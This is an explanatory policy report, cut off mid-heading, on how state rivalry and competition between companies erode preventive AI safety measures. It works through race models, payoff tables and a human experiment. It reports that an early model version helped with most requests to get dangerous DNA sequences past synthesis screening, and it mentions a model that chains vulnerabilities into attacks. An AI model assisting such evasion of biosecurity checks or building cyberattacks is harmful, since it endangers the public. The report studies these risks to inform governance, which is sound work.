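# Why rivalry between states and domestic politics make it harder to prevent harm from AI

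## What it means to prevent harm from AI, and who is competing

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm by accident, when a system behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and by misuse, when somebody uses a working system to do harm. Governments and companies can prevent such harm at the outset by acting before it occurs, above all before a developer trains or releases a dangerous system, through tests, licences and limits on training. They can also respond once harm has begun, through measures such as recalls, liability claims, emergency plans and relief. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, and domestic political pressure both affect how much early action governments and companies take. Early action takes money and time now, and its benefit is hard to see because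 the disaster it prevents never happens.

### One dangerous model, two courses of action

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers and the British and US government testing institutes already treat a biological attack aided by AI as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

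To prevent harm, the company lets outsiders test the model before releasing it to the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received access on 26 October 2026. One of its tests asked the model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request, then launched the model on 17 November. If the fix had failed, OpenAI could have held the model back. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being on 30 September, according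 to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

As with most successful prevention, it is hard to say how much harm the SecureBio test averted. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so the repair strengthened a second line of defence, and nobody can know whether an attacker would have reached it.

The company's other option is to release the model and respond to problems as they arise. If the model runs on the company's own servers, staff can watch for misuse and cut people off. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did so in September 2026, when it blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Such monitoring falls between prevention before release and response after harm,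 because the model was already in use but no weapon existed yet. If monitoring misses an attacker, hospitals, police and courts have to respond.

A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological laboratory tasks, says open-weight models need especially careful safeguards for this reason. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers should defer any open release they cannot make safe.

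Responding to harm after it occurs is often good enough. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks by their urgency and by how far their consequences spread. For urgent risks where each incident stays fairly local, it recommends responding rapidly by reporting the incident, containing it and helping the victims. For risks with widespread consequences that are hard to reverse, it prioritizes assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards. A model that writes convincing scam messages poses the first kind of risk, and a model that helps make a pathogen poses the second. Response is still needed for the second kind, because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, it matters most where prevention is difficult.

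### The preventive measures and their costs

Five measures make up most of what governments and companies propose.

| Measure | What it requires | Who bears the cost, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer or outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The developer, in staff time and delay, before the first sale |
| Licensing | A regulator must give permission before training or release | The developer, in waiting and compliance; taxpayers, who fund the regulator; both in advance |
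| Training limits | Developers stay below a cap on computing power, or stop training until set safeguards exist | Developers and investors, who forgo a stronger model; chip and data-centre firms, which lose orders; during development |
| Pacing | Developers deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can keep up | Developers, investors and customers, for as long as the slowdown lasts; the whole country, if rivals press on |
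| Liability that deters in advance | The law makes developers pay for harm, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand | The developer, in precautions and insurance now and in damages if harm follows |

Some of these measures take much more time than others. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it gained access, and OpenAI launched four days later. Pacing takes longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

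At present, developers make most of these decisions. Many have adopted frontier safety policies, which became widespread after a summit of governments and companies in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these policies as if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it has specified in advance if tests show that a model has crossed a set threshold of danger. But the company also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no established mechanism for anyone else to validate that judgement before release.

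Amodei wants legislation to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the proposal's principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei considered both a cap on computing power and pauses in training as ways to slow development, and preferred pauses because they reward companies for building safer technology. A company can resume training once it solves its safety problem, whereas a cap restricts developers however careful they are.

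Liability prevents harm only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) doubt that developers always would, because a harm may be too diffuse to attribute to one company or too large for the company or its insurer to cover. They expect measures taken in advance to work better than lawsuits if AI progress is very rapid or discontinuous.

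### The actors

The companies act first because they build the systems. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out that private corporations, more than states, increasingly control access to frontier models and to the computing power behind them.

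The US and Chinese governments can fund AI development, restrict it, or do both. The US government also has a testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which Amodei suggests Congress could empower to decide when a pause is warranted. Only legislatures can turn one company's promise into a legal duty for all companies. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September 2026 that AI regulation would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority. Voters choose the legislators, and Johnson describes the November 2026 midterm election as defined in part by a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Allied states have smaller AI industries and their own reasons to move quickly. Chatham House observes that the middle powers are staking their growth on AI, and that Britain explicitly ranks innovation above regulation.

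As of early December 2026, the strongest models are American, and the best open-weight models, those with downloadable weights, are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading models. The comparison covers only public models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

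### Three contests that share the name "race"

In this report, a race is a contest in which each side gains by being ahead and so has a reason to hurry. People use the word for at least three contests, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A military arms race is a build-up of weapons in which each state responds to the other's. The standard example is the naval rivalry of the late 19th century, which an observer could follow by counting battleships. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that AI does not fit this model because it is a software tool, no agreed measure shows who is ahead, and dozens of private firms build it for profit. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, objected to the nuclear comparison on similar grounds, since AI is many technologies and most of its uses are probably not military. These objections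 are right about most of the industry, but they are weaker for the small number of frontier systems whose abilities in cyberattack or weapons design directly interest armed forces.

The contest for economic and technological leadership is wider and slower, covering research, industrial use, and whose products the rest of the world adopts. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five separate races between the United States and China, including one to integrate AI into the economy and one to shape the global technology market. A country can lead in some of these races while trailing in others. Lawfare adds that this competition has no finish line, because capabilities spread quickly from whoever develops them. If so, a country that delays by a few months loses little more than a temporary advantage.

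Companies compete for customers, researchers and investment. The first to market may lock in users and acquire scarce talent or hardware. Askell and colleagues note that being first does not always bring an advantage, and that latecomers often do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. They add that the competition may never end, in which case firms hurry just to stay ahead.

A national law that binds every domestic company can reduce the competitive pressure between those companies, since none falls behind another by obeying it. The law doesn't reduce the pressure between countries, and may increase it. An agreement between governments could ease competition between countries, but easing a military race would also require each side to let the other verify what it is building. People arguing about "the AI race" often switch from one contest to another, for instance by citing national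 security to defend a company's launch date.

Katja Grace points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that many people are building AI very fast, but that this does not mean speed serves even their own selfish interests. Whether it does depends on the payoffs.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has a standard model for the pessimistic case. In it, two countries each choose either to test their AI and wait for the results or to rush. The numbers rank the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Country A's number first in each pair.

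| | B tests and waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests and waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Neither country has to be stupid or malicious for this to happen, and a promise to wait changes nothing unless it is binding. The same argument applies to two companies.

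The argument depends on the 4 being larger than the 3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives one reason it might be, which is that states care about relative strength. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any pause lowers security while the rival continues. This conclusion is partly built into the model, though, because in the model safety only slows growth, and a country gains nothing by avoiding a catastrophe.

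The ranking can change once the risk of catastrophe is included. If rushing ahead alone carries a serious danger of losing control of the system, A may value that outcome at 2.5 instead of 4. A then prefers to wait as long as it trusts B to wait, and rushes only if it expects B to rush. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this "trust dilemma" describes a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) better than the prisoner's dilemma does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the prisoner's dilemma as one case among several, with the outcome depending largely on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be.

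In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether players face a dilemma depends on how risky it is to cut corners. Before accounting for that risk, two players who both cut corners expect 68 points each, and two who both play safe expect 59. Playing safe is better for the pair only if the risk of losing those points exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The players face a dilemma only above that threshold, where cutting corners is still tempting in every round even though they would jointly do better by playing safe. The threshold is specific to this game and its invented payoffs, but real governments that disagree about the size of the risk may also disagree about whether they face a dilemma.

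### Costs that fall on others

The payoff table leaves out everyone who is not a player. An externality is a harm that someone's action does to others, and that the person therefore doesn't count when deciding what to do. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians who didn't buy it.

Some invented figures show the effect for AI. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. A safety programme that removes the danger for $300 million would be worthwhile for the world, but the company would lose money on it. This calculation doesn't depend on competition, so even a monopolist, which faces no prisoner's dilemma, would spend too little on safety.

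The same reasoning applies to countries. A pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system would spread beyond the state that allowed it, but each state bears the burden of its own restraint alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that each country therefore gains when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefers to keep its own.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar mismatch when they questioned 272 experts over three rounds. The panel held developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. It also ranked competitive dynamics, meaning hasty development by companies or states trying to get ahead, among the five most severe of 24 risks. The panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five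 years if existing practices continue, and 10% or less with pragmatic mitigations in place. These are averaged opinions, but they suggest that most of the panel thought the danger from competition could be reduced. How, then, do rivalry between states and domestic politics make early action less likely, and how strong is each mechanism?

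## How competition lowers the level of safety each side chooses

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country either tests or rushes, but real developers make finer choices, such as how many weeks to spend on tests and how much computing power to give to safety research. Pressure from a rival can lead them to cut back on safety a little at a time, without anyone deciding to be reckless. Several formal models describe how far safety falls and what limits the fall, and one experiment gave paid volunteers a similar choice.

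### A lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Much of the later theory starts from this model. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome.

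Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's win. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

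Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Call the leader's safety level s and the enmity between the teams e. The follower can still win if it sets its own safety just below s − 0.2, which cancels the leader's head start. Winning that way is worth almost s − 0.2 to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI works. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. So the follower undercuts the leader whenever s − 0.2 > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > 0.2/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = 0.2/e. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

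With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, it chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Even with the lower enmity, the leader can't do better by choosing a higher safety level. At 0.5, the follower expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from losing. To win, it would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.30, and it would then expect just under 0.30, so it has no reason to do so. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower would expect 0.48 from losing but almost 0.60 from winning, so it would lower its safety level enough to win. The leader could take every precaution only if enmity were 0.2 or lower.

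Neither team wants a disaster, and the leader would take more precautions if the follower were further behind. The formula also implies that two exactly tied teams take no precautions unless enmity is zero. This extreme result comes from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Luck also matters in a real race, so a small cut in safety would improve a team's chances without guaranteeing a win.

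By the formula, a longer lead or lower enmity makes the winner safer. Bova and colleagues study whether firms could lower enmity by all promising to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner has to donate half of the prize, and each firm regards the donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster, then by their formula an enmity of 0.4 has the same effect as one of about 0.22. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9. The firms still have to believe that the winner would keep the promise, and after winning it might be powerful enough to obstruct a court case.

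### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams behave less safely when they know more about each other. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

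A team that knows nothing about either side's capability can't tell whether the race is close, so a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning only slightly but is certain to make its own AI more dangerous. When two teams know they are almost level, each can see that a small cut would decide the race, so they keep cutting in response to each other. Teams that discover a wide gap become safer, but wide gaps are less common. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two teams' capabilities, which averages one third when capabilities are random.

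Adding teams raises the chance of disaster both when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. With five teams, the chance is 80% in the first case and 83% in the second. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

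Public rankings, like the index that put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the American leaders, supply this kind of information. The model isn't a good reason for governments to suppress them, because each team in it chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the other does. Real rivals can respond, which changes how they can use information.

### How much of the haste comes from the prize

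Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models speed directly and tries to measure the reasons companies go so fast. In the model, three laboratories pass through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a laboratory that moves slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

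In the model, three racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set that share to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 6%. The rule would nearly halt capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power. The laboratories would still finish the period because their stock of computing power doubles every six months.

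The three laboratories move faster when they race than they would under the common rule, for two reasons. The first is an externality, since each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and the other two bear the rest. The second is the contest for commercial leadership. Arriving a month earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning but lowers its rivals' odds by the same amount, so the three together gain nothing from hurrying.

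Gan compares the two forces by asking how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a laboratory would accept the delay. Under the common rule, a 0.25% reduction is enough to make up for receiving the benefits later. The externality adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest adds 7.5, so a racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times as much. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force or both.

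| What drives the laboratories | Share of computing power on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The contest and the externality (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| The externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest for the prize and the externality together produce a much faster race than either does alone. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, and the prize is the largest of those benefits. Because the two forces interact, it is hard to say how much of the gap between racing and the common rule is due to the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%.

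Gan says the inputs are illustrative assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development. Gan then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes the laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research. Because Gan assumes a speed, finds that impatience and the externality are too weak to explain it, and attributes the rest to the prize, the model can't test whether companies race because of the prize.

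The results also change with the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%, and the contest would explain less than half of the gap on average. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher estimates the danger at 5 to 10%. Below about 12%, racing at the assumed speed is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest, because at least one laboratory would gain by changing its choice. The order of the outcomes in the table is more reliable than the figures.

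With that caution, the model shows why modest measures may disappoint. If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%. If all three must raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they take more computing power from their customers and race faster. The probability of catastrophe is then 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

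In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. They also find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can make sense because a firm that stays out may still suffer if a rival's system fails.

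### When rivals can hold each other back

The laboratories in Gan's model fix their research shares for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and the result is less pessimistic. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing with the threshold.

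The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two cutoffs. Let α be the proportional growth in a firm's profit from one unit of its own progress, β the proportional loss from one unit of its rival's progress, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

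Below 0.5, the firms race, because racing together makes each firm's profit grow faster by 0.5 than pacing together does, and this outweighs the added risk of losing everything. A promise to pace for ever would not hold, since either firm could do better by racing, whatever the other did. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing for ever is the only equilibrium outcome.

Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm whose rival races regardless would lose by slowing down, because it would give up the profit from its own progress and still suffer from its rival's. Which equilibrium results depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, the danger is so great that a firm is better off slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

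When risk is low and only racing is possible, racing makes both firms better off, so they are not in a dilemma. People outside the firms may be much worse off, but the firms don't count those losses, so a risk that is low for shareholders may be unacceptable to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. Liability or regulation that made them do so could make pacing possible in an industry where it otherwise wouldn't be.

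Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing, but the starting point also matters. Even when the risk is high, a leader already far beyond the safety threshold may keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued exposure to disaster. Restraint is therefore easier to establish before the gap between capability and safety widens.

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read these statements as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did, which would put the real industry in the middle region. However, executives risk little by saying this while no such agreement is on offer.

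### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see only what a company could do some time ago. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. Suppose the delay is six months and safety progresses at half of a company's top speed. A company that secretly stops keeping pace with safety and races will be three months of full-speed work ahead of the safe path by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer delay makes this permanent lead larger and cheating more tempting.

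At high risk, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is, and at low risk they can't, however short it is. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit organisation, follow their internal research. Even then, transparency doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing is also an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race, both will race even when their research is visible.

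*Racing to Ruin* models rival firms that can't resume development once they stop. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first do harm, because each firm prefers to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

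These results seem to conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information raises the risk, but the models differ in what a team can do with what it learns. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns how close the race is, makes one choice, and has no chance to respond afterwards. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to a slower pace, and the prospect of being found out discourages cheating. Ideally, firms would reveal whether they have kept to the agreed pace without revealing how close the race is. This is difficult in practice because a firm proves that it has kept to the pace largely by showing how capable its models are.

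### From companies to states

Most of these models are of companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and parts of the reasoning do. A severe catastrophe would harm both countries, whichever of them caused it. Each country sees only part of what the other does, can respond over time, and fears that a rival will use any pause to move ahead.

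The value of winning is likely to differ between companies and governments. A company that loses a race may lose customers, but its owners can invest elsewhere. A government may see a rival's supremacy as a threat to the country's independence. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means an enmity close to 1, and a leader with the same lead of 0.2 then accepts an 80% chance of disaster instead of 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar argument without a formal model, and suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

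Governments also have more to lose from a disaster than companies do. In the company models, a disaster only ends profits, whereas a state could lose its population. In the model of racing teams, a state with an enmity of 1 would find a disaster and a rival's win equally bad. Roussel and colleagues instead let the cost of a catastrophe exceed the whole benefit of a safe win, so a state may fear a disaster even more than its rival's supremacy. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state races and none if it pauses. The temptation to race is strongest when the two states are almost level, and only a very high perceived cost of catastrophe overcomes it. When one state is clearly ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The leader's restraint may then do little to persuade the follower to pause.

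States may care more than companies about relative position. Two companies can both grow richer as AI improves, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that equal progress raises both firms' profits. Two states competing only for power gain nothing when both advance equally, which brings β close to α in the formulas above. The lower cutoff then falls towards zero while the upper one stays the same, so the region where only racing is possible almost disappears and the region where the outcome depends on expectations grows. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that rivalry over power makes a race inevitable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reached that conclusion only because the states in its model gain nothing by avoiding a catastrophe.

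States also have to manage competition within their own borders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a contest between two identical players but acknowledges that the real race may also involve private companies and smaller states. An American president who agreed to slow down would still have to restrain several competing laboratories, and China's leaders would face the same task at home. A government can impose the kind of common rule that Gan describes within its own country, but no authority can impose one on both countries.

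Secrecy may also be a bigger problem between states than between companies. A company eventually has to release its AI systems to earn money from them, which reveals roughly how far it has got. An intelligence agency or an army can use a system for years without revealing it. In the model with hidden progress, this amounts to a longer delay, which makes pacing harder to sustain unless both sides consider the risk very high.

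Fear of domination, secrecy and the lack of a common authority all reduce the level of safety a state would choose, but the scale of what it could lose increases it.

### An experiment with paired players

The models assume that players calculate correctly. To see how real people behave, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online to play the game, and analysed the decisions of 338 of them in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each volunteer acted as a company in a technological race against one other participant.

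In every round, each player chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced the player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. If both played safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. When they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

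Unsafe moves also built up a risk of a setback, but only for a player who won or tied. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk equalled the proportion of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how often people played unsafe, alongside the points each player could expect if both played unsafe in every round of a nine-round game. The benchmark is again the 59 points each player can expect if both always play safe.

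| Maximum risk of a setback | Average share of unsafe moves | Expected points for each player if both always play unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

When the maximum risk was 90%, people still chose the unsafe move more than half of the time, even though constant unsafe play by both sides is ruinous. The rules partly explain this. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Playing unsafe once is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. The follower in the model of racing teams faces the same temptation, because a small cut in safety can win the entire prize.

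The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected each person's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first groups behaved. That group played unsafe more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for personal characteristics and the course of the game.

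The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe play. In the simplest regression that included that move, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The effect remained clear when the researchers added the participant's first move and let the predictors interact. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

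The experiment provides weaker evidence for the fear of falling behind in the paper's title, though that fear may well be real. The researchers looked at the effect of falling behind only after their registered hypotheses had failed. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This effect was barely significant when the regression included the participant's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the relationship was reversed.

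Such a game shows that people can take risks in a race without having a taste for danger. They may do so because a rival has just done it, and raising the risk from 60% to 90% may hardly affect them. If officials react in a similar way, evidence that the other side is being careful could slow them down more than a warning about the dangers of AI. The experiment can't confirm this hypothesis, which needs to be tested by research on real governments.

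The game differs from international politics in ways that could change the result in either direction. Participants played alone for a few pounds, without advisers, parliaments or voters. They couldn't negotiate or sign agreements, which are the main ways governments can avoid a race. But they saw exactly what their rival had done after every round, while governments often have to guess and may react to an unsafe move that never happened. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players didn't have the common interest in restraint that shared danger gives rivals. The researchers also warn that each move depends on the whole history of the game, so a link between one player's move and the next doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

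Replacing the volunteers with language models would not easily overcome these limits. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had models play the same game, and extended it to more than two companies. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people varied more. The models would therefore misrepresent even the volunteers, who were already a distant stand-in for a cabinet deciding whether to match a foreign rival.

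## The argument that safety rules would hand the lead to China

Officials who oppose safety rules argue that the rules would slow American developers while China carried on, leaving the United States less secure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Three months later, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In its advice to the White House, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

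Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects these statements and calls the belief behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice": win first and tidy up later. Companies use it in their lobbying too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI brings decisive security benefits.
2. The country that has the lead can keep it.
3. Safety rules slow developers enough to put the lead at risk.
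4. The security lost by slowing down exceeds the security gained from safer systems.

All four have to be true. A country has no reason to give up its safety rules if it would keep its lead with them, or lose it even without them.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains why it might matter so much who builds the leading AI systems first. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead. It could also let an army deploy a new capability within weeks. Whoever builds the leading systems will shape the rules for using them, and Anthropic wants democracies to do that. The company gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built an equally capable model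 first, the Chinese government would have had these abilities before anyone else.

Government tests suggest that a gap of some months can matter in cyber capabilities. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model tried to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the results, Chris McGuire put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

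Defenders can use those months. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

That benefit is real but not decisive. A lead would be decisive only if it let one country disarm or coerce the other before the other caught up. Tests on simulated, undefended networks can't show that a lead would do this.

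### How long the lead is

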